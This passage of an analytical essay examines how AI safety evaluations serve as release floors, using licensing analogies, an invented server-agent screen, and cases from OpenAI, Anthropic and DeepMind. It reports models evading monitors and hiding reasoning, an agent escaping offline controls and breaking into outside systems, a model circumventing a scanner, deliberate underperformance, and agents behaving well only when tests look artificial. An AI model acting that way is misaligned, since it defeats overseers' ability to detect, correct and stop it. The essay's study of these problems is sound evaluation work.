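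An earlier paper, *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Domain Critical Errors in a Performance Assessment* (Davis-Becker and Buckendahl, 2011), studied a year of results from the same exam. Candidates failed 31 times on three of its four procedures, and in 22 of those cases only because of a critical error. An error counted only if at least two examiners, normally out of three, reported it independently. Across all four procedures, examiners reported 280 critical errors, and colleagues confirmed 111 (40%) of them. It is unclear from these figures whether the unconfirmed reports were mistaken or the other examiners missed real errors.

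The agreement rule protects candidates more than patients. Suppose each of three examiners notices 60% of real critical errors and wrongly reports one in 5% of sound procedures:

| Rule | Real errors that count | Sound procedures that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Any one report counts | 94% | 14% |
| Two of three must agree | 65% | 0.7% |

AI testers don't have to choose between these rules immediately, because they can keep the full transcript and run the situation again. A single report that a model attacked an outsider can delay a release while other reviewers examine it, even if a formal flag requires their agreement. Asking whether a mistake can be corrected also works for AI agents, since it distinguishes writing clumsy code from deleting the only copy of a database.

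### Checking the screen

The designer should report the share of positive controls that the complete procedure catches. Controls with obvious faults make a screen look better than it is. A screen that catches a model trained to sabotage everything may still miss one that misbehaves in 1 task out of 100.

Evaluation designers can adapt a method from licensing to set the line, using borderline dangerous models as controls. In the borderline-group method that Kane describes, judges identify candidates who only just meet the standard and set the passing score at those candidates' median. A line at the median of the borderline dangerous models would miss about half of them, so designers should choose a lower score, such as one that 95% of these controls exceed.

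A published result also needs a list of what the screen leaves out. Only about a third of the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed provide one. A developer can do this without revealing any questions, for example by disclosing that a biology screen covers planning and design but not laboratory work.

### How long a result lasts

Firefighters lose aerobic capacity with age, so Kane suggests that a department may want recruits who comfortably exceed the minimum. An AI evaluation also needs a margin, because people find better ways to use the same model weights, and the ability a tester could bring out tends to rise. The size of the margin limits how long a result stays valid. If the pass mark is 6 points below the dangerous level and better tools add 2 points a month, the result is valid for at most three months. For similar reasons, Google DeepMind (2024) planned to test often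 enough to get notice before a model reached a critical level.

An evaluation result should expire early after changes such as further training, new tools or wider permissions. Gilbert + Tobin's summary of the EU code mentions lighter evaluations throughout a model's life and a new risk assessment before the developer updates its report on the model. A developer that has published the weights can't recall the model when a result expires, so the original margin has to cover whatever users may do with the model later.

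Repeated testing uses up questions. Some continuing certification programmes show doctors the answers immediately, so the organisers write and try out new questions every year. Software can produce hundreds of questions from one template, but Margolis and colleagues find little evidence to rule out that seeing one of these questions helps with another. The same concern applies to AI evaluations built from templates, especially if a model has trained on earlier versions.

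Limiting the number of attempts reduces lucky passes. If a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing each time, allowing two attempts instead of five cuts its chance of passing at least once from 67% to 36%. Exam boards have considered counting the average or most recent score instead of the best one, or raising the passing score for people who failed before. Raising the passing score creates legal questions about equal treatment. Developers have no comparable claim on a model's behalf, so a stricter test after a model is flagged is easier to defend. Developers should register each attempt before it starts so that the count is accurate.

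### When the minimum becomes the target

People work towards whatever they have to pass. Margolis and colleagues report that medical schools plan teaching around exam outlines. This helps if an outline covers the whole field, but does harm if schools neglect whatever it omits. A developer might similarly fix only the problems the screen tests for, even if it would have done more without a published minimum.

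Aiming only to pass an evaluation does little harm when passing it requires the safety people want. Builders in an earthquake zone may do only what the code requires, but a building that can withstand the required stress is still safer than one that can't. By contrast, a model that refuses a familiar list of jailbreaks may fail to refuse a new one. Designers can reduce this problem by publishing the topics a test covers but keeping its items secret and replacing them regularly. They can also raise the minimum when better protection becomes practical. A developer can still decide that the minimum is enough, and only requirements beyond the screen can prevent that.

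### When a strict minimum blocks useful systems

A screen that wrongly stops a model can keep people from benefiting from it. Kane includes the availability and cost of lawyers among the factors to weigh when setting their passing score. But shortages also create pressure to lower the score. Margolis and colleagues cite 1989 research finding that licensing bodies often lowered passing scores when professionals were in short supply, although this goes against current professional standards. A developer is similarly tempted to loosen its screen when a competitor is about to release a model.

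Because a screen can block useful systems, there is good reason to count false positives when setting the threshold, and to drop any screen as loosely connected to harm as the old height rules were. This doesn't justify moving the threshold after a particular model has failed, because the standard would then depend on the model. The floor blocks only release without further safeguards, so a flagged model may still be released with them.

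### An invented screen from start to finish

This example and its numbers are invented. A company plans to release an AI agent that maintains other firms' servers. The company designs a screen for harmful acts that are unauthorised and irreversible.

Its engineers list 40 possible mistakes and rate each for frequency, harm and whether a customer could correct it. Clumsy scripts are common and easy to score, but customers can rewrite them, so the engineers leave them out. They keep three mistakes: deleting backups, erasing security logs and sending private data to outsiders.

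A panel of security specialists, customers and an insurer, none of whom gains from the release, sets the standard. An agent is unacceptable if it commits any one of the acts in more than 1 in 100 tempting situations. Because test situations may be less tempting than real ones, the panel adds a margin and sets the line at 1 in 200. The testers write 600 independent situations for each act. By the rule of three, if an act never occurs in 600 situations, the upper bound on its rate is 1 in 200, so one confirmed occurrence of any act flags the agent.

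An agent that deletes backups in 1 in 100 situations has about a 0.2% chance of passing that part. An excellent agent that commits each act in 1 in 10,000 situations would still fail the whole screen about 16% of the time. The panel accepts this because a false flag delays the release by a few weeks, while a lost backup can ruin a customer. Three reviewers read every suspicious transcript. A report from any one of them puts the release on hold, and a flag requires two of them to agree.

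To check the screen, the testers train 40 agents to commit one of the acts in about 1 of every 100 situations. The screen flags 38 of them, so at 95% confidence, the share of such agents it catches in the long run could be as low as 85%. The screen uses so many situations that almost none of these agents should pass by chance, so the testers investigate the two misses. Both agents behaved well whenever the server looked artificial. The company publishes this weakness along with the result.

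A clean result is valid for six months, and only for the version, tools and permissions that the company tested. Every round uses new situations. The company may make two attempts in that period, but it must register each one in advance and publish its result. If an attempt raises a flag, the company must find and fix the cause before trying again.

On its first attempt, the agent commits none of the acts. *Testing Basics* (2017), a research brief on the bar exam, describes a pass as meeting a minimum threshold of knowledge and skill that isn't sufficient for practice. The company's statement is just as limited:

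> On its first registered attempt, this version of the agent, with the listed tools and permissions, committed none of the three named acts in 1,800 test situations. The same screen caught 38 of 40 agents trained to commit those acts. For six months, this result removes one reason against releasing the agent. It is no evidence about other harms or about how the agent would behave if it recognised the test.

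## What a floor implies for deployment decisions

The company in the invented example has removed one reason against releasing its server agent, but it still has to decide which customers get the agent and when. The definition of a floor covers only flagged models, which need further safeguards before release. A developer also needs to know what to do after a clean result and after an unclear one, and the answer depends on how bad a mistake would be.

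### From a result to a response

In the example of the 1,000 models, about 40 safe models pass the better test for every dangerous one. If a general release of a dangerous model does 1,000 times the damage of delaying a safe one, 40 to 1 isn't nearly good enough. But suppose the developer first gives the model to 200 vetted customers and monitors what it does, so that a mistake does only 20 times the damage of a delay. In that case, 40 to 1 is good enough.

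The trial also produces evidence. If it exposes 90% of the remaining dangerous models, it leaves about 400 safe ones for each dangerous one, which may justify a wider trial. A second, independent trial that works equally well would raise the ratio to about 4,000 to 1, and a general release would then be reasonable.

A developer can therefore take the next step after a clean evaluation result if that step is small. Some steps are larger than they look. A trial with two hundred customers is too large if any one of them could use the model to start an epidemic, and a developer that releases the model's weights can't take them back. A trial also won't reveal a harm that ordinary customers never provoke, so a clean trial shouldn't change the estimate of how likely that harm is.

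Unclear results need a different calculation. Suppose safeguards cost 1 unit, and leaving them off a dangerous model does 100 units of damage. The safeguards are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. Testers who can't tell whether a model has crossed a danger threshold will rarely put the chance that low, so an unclear result should count as a flag. If the damage were only 2 units, the chance would have to exceed 50%, and an unclear result alone wouldn't justify the safeguards.

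Whether a response is justified also depends on how much would be lost by taking it. If halting development would lose 30 units of value and the damage at stake is 100 units, the chance of danger has to exceed 30% to justify a halt, even if nothing else would prevent the damage. A safeguard that loses much less can be justified at a much lower chance of danger.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Flag, and the safeguards withstand testing | Deploy with those safeguards |
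| Flag, and the safeguards are adequate only for some users | Deploy only to those users |
| Flag, and no safeguard is adequate | Halt |
| Unclear result about a severe harm | Treat it as a flag |
| Unclear result about a minor, reversible harm | Take the next limited step and monitor |
| Clean result | Take the next limited step |

### Scope, supervision and withdrawal

Licensing authorities can grant or refuse a licence, but they can also limit it to certain work, require a beginner to practise under supervision, and revoke it later. AI developers can similarly stage access to a model, monitor it in use, and withdraw it.

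OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes staged access. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and release to outsiders, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust a model's alignment to prevent harm.

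Letting staff use the model is a significant step because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before taking it, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor, partly by replaying records of earlier coding work. Releasing the model to outsiders gives access to people who want to cause harm, so OpenAI adds more evaluations, outside testers for its most capable models, and investigations that can connect suspicious activity across several accounts. It reserves some abilities for vetted users, through one programme for cyber defence and another for the life sciences.

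Monitoring a deployed model resembles supervised practice. OpenAI runs classifiers that check GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and actions and stop whatever looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding agent, the user may be able to review the action. Elsewhere the task stops, which OpenAI admits will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

The supervision is weaker than it appears because it depends partly on what the model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to commit certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. The AI newsletter Transformer quotes OpenAI safety researcher Tomek Korbak as "deeply worried" by the trend. If supervisors see less of what a model does, an uneventful trial gives the developer less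 reason to widen the model's access.

Withdrawal has to be fast, because a model can do a lot before anyone intervenes. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research agent that should have been offline used a configuration fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected the activity within 15 minutes and that a person began to check three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. An agent that acts once a second could take 9,000 actions in that time. The company now has a central system that can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds, whatever the researchers' own code does.

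OpenAI also paused internal use of a model that had deliberately circumvented a scanner and openly written that it was doing so. The company rebuilt the safeguards to examine whole sequences of actions, because each action could look acceptable even when the outcome was not.

For some models, the safety evaluation is itself dangerous. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI's models got past the controls that kept them offline and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A research model that OpenAI had never planned to release was mainly responsible, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have covered it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets the company's capability thresholds, deals with this by requiring safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to deploy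 it.

### Claude Opus 4: doubt treated as a flag

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections it had never before applied to a released model. Anthropic explained in its report on the decision that Opus 4 did so much better than the previous model on key evaluations that the company "could not rule out the need" for these protections, though it had not established that the model needed them.

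Anthropic's policy required stronger protections for a model that had reached a threshold, and for one that the company hadn't yet determined to be sufficiently far below it. Anthropic therefore had to show that a model was far enough below the threshold before relying on weaker protections. OpenAI later adopted a similar presumption for cybersecurity, planning as though each new model could reach OpenAI's High level.

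Anthropic's precaution imposed a fairly small burden. Anthropic added classifiers that screened requests and answers in real time, but only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft, including a limit on how fast data could leave the company's systems. The weights are so large that a thief would have to move an unusual amount of data, which gives the company a chance to notice and block the transfer.

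Anthropic also kept the right to remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. That is reasonable, since a developer that could never reverse a precaution taken under uncertainty would have a strong reason to avoid taking one. But the later evidence would have to be better than the evidence behind the original doubt, so repeating the same tests until one came out low would not be enough.

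Anthropic therefore used the tests as a floor for ASL-3, counting doubt as a reason to flag the model. It also ruled out the need for ASL-4, and treated a clean result as sufficient grounds for leaving that level's protections off. Under any policy with several thresholds, a model flagged at one level has to be cleared at the next, so the developer uses its evaluations to certify a narrow claim, even when it treats them as a floor overall.

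### The zone of ambiguity

By February 2026, Anthropic was treating the kind of doubt it had about Opus 4 as a standing problem. When Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets its thresholds and safeguards, it said that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a model was low, but it couldn't make a strong case from the tests that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic calls this situation the "zone of ambiguity".

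When safeguards are inexpensive, the decision rule handles this situation well by treating the models as flagged, as Anthropic did. Expensive responses are harder to justify. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found that its own uncertainty made the case weak. The same doubt that persuades a company to pay for its own classifiers won't persuade its competitors to spend 30 times as much.

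In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that version 3 dropped this commitment and turned the most demanding security standards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less responsible developers could take the lead, and that the old policy had given it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences would have been so serious.

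Any floor has an incentive problem when the organisation that interprets the test also bears the consequences of a flag. Harsher consequences make the floor look stricter, but they also give the developer more reason to conclude that the result is unclear and any remaining doubt is small. It would be better to let someone else decide whether the model has crossed the line than to make the consequences milder, because some dangers need an expensive response.

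Version 3 requires outside review of some of Anthropic's reports, but Williams and Freund point out that the conditions are narrow, and conclude that for now the company will be "grading its own homework". They still came to see the new version fairly positively, because the old commitment already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor pressed ahead without equivalent ones, and they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

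The main replacement for the pause is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It describes how a model's abilities, the ways it could cause harm and the protections fit together, and assesses the overall risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by chief executive Amodei (2026), refers readers to the redacted August 2026 report as part of the company's effort to inform the public about these risks.

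In a Risk Report, test results are one kind of evidence among several, so no single evaluation certifies that a model is safe. But the overall assessment is also less binding than a floor. Williams and Freund note that a company could conclude in its report that the risk is unacceptably high and still justify deployment. Readers would learn why the company went ahead, which is valuable, but a flagged model without adequate safeguards might still be released.

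### Astra: a flag followed by a release

OpenAI first had a doubt about Astra, which soon became a definite flag. The company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced the doubt within a day of its arising. Over the following weeks, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards and tested the model further.

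Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it also built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file. These results are strong evidence for flagging Astra, because it actually found new flaws and built working attacks.

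OpenAI needed a different kind of evidence to show that Astra was safe enough to release. It could have taken the next limited step if Astra had not been flagged, but after the flag, its own framework required it to show that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. People still have to judge how much risk is acceptable under that standard. When tested with requests for forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 20 times would get past the model's refusals at least once about 83% of the time. OpenAI therefore relied on further safeguards, such as classifiers, stricter treatment of risky accounts, and investigation after the fact.

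OpenAI also needed evidence that Astra wouldn't attack anyone on its own initiative. It gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident and checked whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. The result is encouraging, but Astra often recognises tests, and in UK AISI's simulated exercises it tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 32% of runs.

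The ability tests worked as a floor because a flag led to delay, stronger protections and restricted access to the most advanced hacking abilities. The tests of safeguards and alignment came closer to a certificate, because OpenAI used good results on them to support the claim that the remaining risk was acceptable. Giving the advanced abilities to a small group of testers first fits the rule for a clean result, but the general release relied more heavily on the evidence.

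In September 2026, after Astra's release, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites New York Times reporting on the reason.

The different outcomes make sense given the safeguards available. A classifier can block many requests for hacking help even if the model would have answered them. Deception by the model is harder to contain from outside, particularly when monitors depend on the model's own account of its reasoning. Halting deployment is the right response when an evaluation flags a risk and the developer has no adequate safeguard against it, and here the evaluation served purely as a floor.

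### Mythos 5.2: a clean result at the higher threshold

In November 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

Anthropic treated the model as below the line because of the clean result, so here the evaluation served as a certificate, though for only one danger. This doesn't mean Anthropic was wrong. But the harm is about as severe as any, so under the decision rule any substantial doubt should have counted as a flag. Anthropic went a good part of the way towards that with Mythos 5.1, when it added extra biology safeguards after the same official result.

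Mowshowitz's doubt is about the next model more than this one. If abilities grow steadily, a developer can see a threshold coming and prepare. After a jump, the warning from even a perfect test may come too late, because the developer has no safeguards ready and its staff may already be using the model. Tests for CB-2 are also slow. The deciding evidence on Mythos 5.1 came from specialists who had spent time working with it, and their impressions of one model are weak evidence about a successor that is suddenly much better. The sensible precaution is to give a new model to only a few people until the specialists have finished testing it, even if the last model's result was clean.

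### Approval by a regulator

These companies all applied rules they had written themselves. Governments could apply the rules instead, and the best-known model is the licensing of new drugs by agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine what they call approval regulation, in which a government requires a minimum of experiments and bases permission to sell a product at least partly on the results.

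The FDA uses different rules for testing a drug and for selling it. A company that wants to try a new drug on people sends the agency its earlier results and may begin 30 days later unless the agency puts the trial on hold. This rule works like a floor, because the company can start as long as the agency has found no sufficient objection. The first trials usually involve a few dozen people, and later ones hundreds or thousands. To sell the drug, the company has to show that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use, which is much closer to a certificate.

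Carpenter and Ezell conclude that a simple copy of this system would suit advanced AI poorly. The product is hard to define because a model changes with further training and new tools, while a drug is a fixed substance. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the worst harms. The risks can spread far beyond the person who uses the model, and several companies may share responsibility for one application. Carpenter and Ezell hope that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation will ease some of these problems.

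Most of these difficulties are a bigger problem for final approval than for a power to stop the next step. A regulator that can't estimate the total risk of a general-purpose model can still recognise that the model has built a working attack on a browser. The difficulty of defining the product affects both, because an agency that can delay a model also needs to know whether a version with new tools counts as a new model.

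Opponents of approval object that companies shouldn't need a government "permission slip". In *Permissionless Innovation*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer argues more generally that people should be free to experiment unless someone can make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. There are good reasons for this view. People blame an agency for a dangerous product it approved, but hardly ever for a useful one it delayed, so it tends to be too cautious. Large companies can afford the paperwork better than small ones. Official approval based on weak tests could also give the public more confidence than the evidence justifies.

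The last of these objections is strong against making a clean result a legal certificate of safety, but much weaker against a power to block, under which the government never declares a model safe. Thierer's default also works best for harms that people can correct afterwards. For an engineered pandemic, a compelling case might not exist until the pandemic had begun. Where the harm is moderate and reversible, his default and the decision rule give much the same advice, which is to deploy the model and monitor it.

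*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. Under the proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. As a voluntary experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for this purpose.

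The power to block resembles the FDA's power to hold a trial, and the waiting period resembles its 30-day wait. Both fit the floor reading, provided somebody examines the model during the wait, since a delay alone produces no evidence. The embedded evaluators matter for the same reason. They also weaken the incentive to avoid flags, because they have employee-like access without being employees. An earlier proposal, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would have developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. An evaluator whom the developer chooses and pays may hesitate to flag its models, so independence needs protection too.

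Terry (2026), in the National Review comment *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception of the proposals outside Anthropic as chilly. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". But OpenAI also wants mandatory national requirements based on what models can do, and it backs California bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors.

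The suspicion about motives also comes from people who want more regulation. Responding to Amodei's first essay on the subject, published in September, Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition makes the risks worse but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to go public. That is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the thresholds or choose the judges, but a poor reason to reject a rule that would bind Anthropic as well.

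### If no test can approve a release

Critics can object, more basically, that if evaluations are only a floor, a warning sign can block a model's release, but a clean result never establishes that the model should be released. So either no model is ever released, or the decision depends on something other than the tests, and the public can't see what it is.

A floor forbids releasing flagged models without safeguards, but other releases remain possible. Bar exams work this way. Passing the exam alone never entitles anyone to practise, yet states license new lawyers every year. An authority makes each decision by considering the exam result along with the candidate's education and character.

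At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. They rely on judgement, and most of the discussion happens in private. Treating the tests as proofs of safety wouldn't change this, because somebody would still have to judge which score was good enough. That decision would be even harder to see, because it would look like a measurement.

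The remedy is to make the judgement public. Before testing, a developer can publish which deployment step a clean result would permit, which users it would reach, what would make the developer end it, and who decides. Afterwards, it can publish the reasons for its decision, including any disagreement among its advisers. Outsiders could then see when a company changes its own standard. Anthropic's Risk Reports are a start, although the company writes them about itself and decides what to redact.

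Staged release makes part of the objection harder to answer. A developer could release a model to researchers, then staff, then vetted customers and finally everyone, with a clean result at each stage but no positive reason to think the model safe. If each of ten steps carried an independent 1% chance of serious harm, which everyone found acceptable, the whole series would carry a chance of nearly 10%. OpenAI learned from the model that circumvented the scanner to examine the whole sequence of actions as well as each single action, and the same lesson applies to releases.

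A developer should have stronger evidence of safety as a release becomes wider and harder to reverse. While it can still limit the damage and withdraw the model, evaluations that find no warning signs may be enough to continue. Before an irreversible step, such as publishing the weights of a highly capable model, the developer needs a positive argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and clean evaluation results alone don't provide one, however many there are.

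## What a floor implies for safety cases

Before taking an irreversible step, a developer needs a positive argument, which can take the form of a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers now also write them for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

AI developers' evidence for such an argument is mostly test results. In 2025, Google DeepMind used test results to argue that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Outside reviewers later examined that argument step by step, so it is a good case for judging how much a clean result can support.

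### How a safety case is built

A safety case has a main claim, for example that a certain model could not cause severe harm in a certain deployment. An argument breaks this claim into smaller ones and gives the reasons they are enough to establish it. Evidence, such as test results, supports the smallest claims.

A defeater is a doubt that, if correct, would undo part of the safety case. Some defeaters contradict a claim directly, as a historical counterexample does. Others give reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, though the claim may still be true. For example, if a model may have failed a test on purpose, its failure is no longer good evidence that it lacks the ability.

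A safety case can easily leave out why its evidence supports its claim. Feakins and colleagues found this gap in a template from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. One claim in the template, that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, rests on evidence with no argument in between, which a licensing examiner would call a missing inference in the validity argument.

### The inability argument

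*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes the inability argument, which is that an AI system is too weak to be dangerous even without any restrictions. A red team first lists ways that users or the system itself could cause unacceptable harm. It then designs proxy tasks such that a system that can't do them couldn't cause those harms either. Finally, the developer trains the system to do the tasks, and it still fails.

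The failure is the only test result in this argument. The developer also has to assume that the training reliably brings out what the system can do, that the system won't gain the ability during deployment, and that the red team is about as good at finding harmful plans as users and the system are.

Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch an argument of this kind for a widely deployed model. They break the claim of inability into several capability red lines and provide evidence that the model crosses none of them. They don't claim that such a case would be sufficient or sound, even for near-future systems.

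It is easy to mistake a system's refusal to cause harm for an inability to cause it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes an example claim that a system is "not capable of causing serious harm", however people modify or use it. The supporting evidence is that training makes the system refuse harmful requests in the tested scenarios. But retraining, which is one way to modify the system, may remove the refusals.

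### DeepMind's argument about scheming

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their scheming inability safety case in May 2025, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, set out the argument in two branches. The first is that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which is the ability to work out and use relevant facts about its own deployment. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

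If H stands for severe harm, S for the stealth and A for the awareness, the argument is:

H → (S ∧ A)
¬S ∨ ¬A
therefore ¬H

The logic is valid, so the case depends on whether the two premises are true. DeepMind supported the claim about stealth by comparing the model to human employees. Ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same.

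The evidence for the other premise comes from the results of two sets of challenges in Google DeepMind's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). In the stealth challenges, the model has to achieve a devious objective without raising suspicion. In one, it works in customer support and has to resolve as many tickets as possible. It can resolve more by breaking the company's rules, but only if an overseer doesn't catch it. In the awareness challenges, the model has to notice that something about its own set-up stands in its way. For example, it might have to switch off a swear-word filter before it can write an angry email.

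| | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 5 | 11 |
| Counted as solved | 2 | 2 |
| Best results | About 44% at swaying a decision ("Decision Sabotage") and 35% on "Oversight Pattern", similar to humans | 42% at giving itself access to more tools |
| Weakest results | Low success rates on the other three | No success in 50 attempts on eight challenges |

If the model never succeeded on eight of the 11 awareness challenges, it succeeded at least once on the other three, but DeepMind counted only two as solved. In the same report, a hacking challenge counts as solved after a single success. The difference between two and three matters little here, but it shows that the passing score is a choice, and the reviewers say that DeepMind called its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

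DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the relevant capability threshold. A model reaches this threshold when its stealth and awareness are high enough that, without further safeguards, DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Saying that a model hasn't reached the threshold therefore implies that DeepMind can rule out this danger, so the definition treats every clean result as proof that the model is safe in this respect.

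### The external review

Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months, or about four person-months in total. They first read it separately and wrote down their doubts, to avoid influencing one another. Then they checked its logic, modelled the system it described, worked out how a model could cause severe harm, and looked for counterexamples. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias. Bloomfield, one of the review's authors, helped develop their method, Assurance 2.0. Some of the team had never worked on safety cases before.

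The reviewers tested the premise about stealth by looking for severe harm that nobody had needed to hide. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. In both cases, someone had access to a privileged system and ordinary controls failed.

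CrowdStrike is a better counterexample than Knight Capital. DeepMind's paper doesn't define severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold at losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. Knight Capital lost less than half of that $1 billion.

Both incidents were also accidents, whereas DeepMind's paper is mainly about scheming. But if one bad update can do that much damage, a misaligned model might only have to make its sabotage look like an honest mistake, which takes some stealth but not world-class stealth. The counterexamples also bear on DeepMind's wording of the claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Phuong clarified the intended claim before the review began, and the reviewers understood the broad wording to be deliberate. DeepMind had assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether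 or not the model was scheming.

This assumption makes the case partly an argument about control, in which a capable model can't do harm because people would stop it. Barrett and colleagues found almost no evidence for this part, only the short comparison with human employees, though DeepMind had labelled its support "threat modelling and examples". The comparison didn't specify who reviews the model's work or who can shut the model down. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

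The reviewers also doubt that a model needs both situational awareness and stealth to cause severe harm. Without situational awareness, it could still get what it needs from its prompt, its memory or a leaked password, and without stealth it could persuade employees to loosen the controls. They recommend that DeepMind show that the model has neither ability.

Suppose DeepMind is 80% sure that the model lacks the stealth and, independently, 80% sure that it lacks the awareness. If severe harm requires both, the chance that the model has what it needs to cause it is 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If either is enough, the chance is 36%. The 4% is too low if a single cause, such as deliberate underperformance, could have spoiled both sets of tests.

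### Six objections to the test evidence

The reviewers' most important criticism is that the test results can't support DeepMind's conclusion. They give six reasons and argue that any one of them, if strong enough, would undermine it:

- The model may have underperformed deliberately. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but offered no argument to exclude it.
- The awareness tests are narrow. Nine of the 11 ask whether the model notices that it has to change a configuration file, so there are only about three distinct tests.
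- Only two of the five stealth tests provide meaningful support. In one the model has to cover its tracks, and in the other it has to word forbidden content so that a monitor misses it. The two tests on which it matched humans are weak evidence against DeepMind's claim.
- Testing a system from the outside can't provide enough assurance for a severe harm, where engineers typically want failure probabilities of around one in a billion.
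- The tests record what the model does, so they can't distinguish a model that lacks awareness from one that has it and doesn't act on it.
- DeepMind gives no argument that behavioural tests are, as a method, sufficient for a conclusion of this kind.

These objections overlap. The worry that a model has awareness but doesn't act on it is very similar to the worry that it underperforms on purpose. The reviewers therefore count overlapping doubts as separate, much as they accuse DeepMind of doing with tests.

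DeepMind partly answers the worry about deliberate underperformance. It reported that the model often failed to think through its situation or find a credible strategy, and sometimes struggled with planning. This suggests a real weakness, unless the model was faking its reasoning as well as its failures. The answer is less convincing for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did.

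These tests could not come close to meeting the demand for one failure in a billion. By the rule of three, no successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to about 6%. An upper bound of one in a billion would require about three billion attempts with no successes, and even one in 10,000 would require 30,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DeepMind, because a scheming model can't retry as freely as someone asking a chatbot for instructions. A failed attempt at sabotage may alert the overseers. But DeepMind would then have to show that overseers notice failed attempts, which leads back to the unsupported part of its case.

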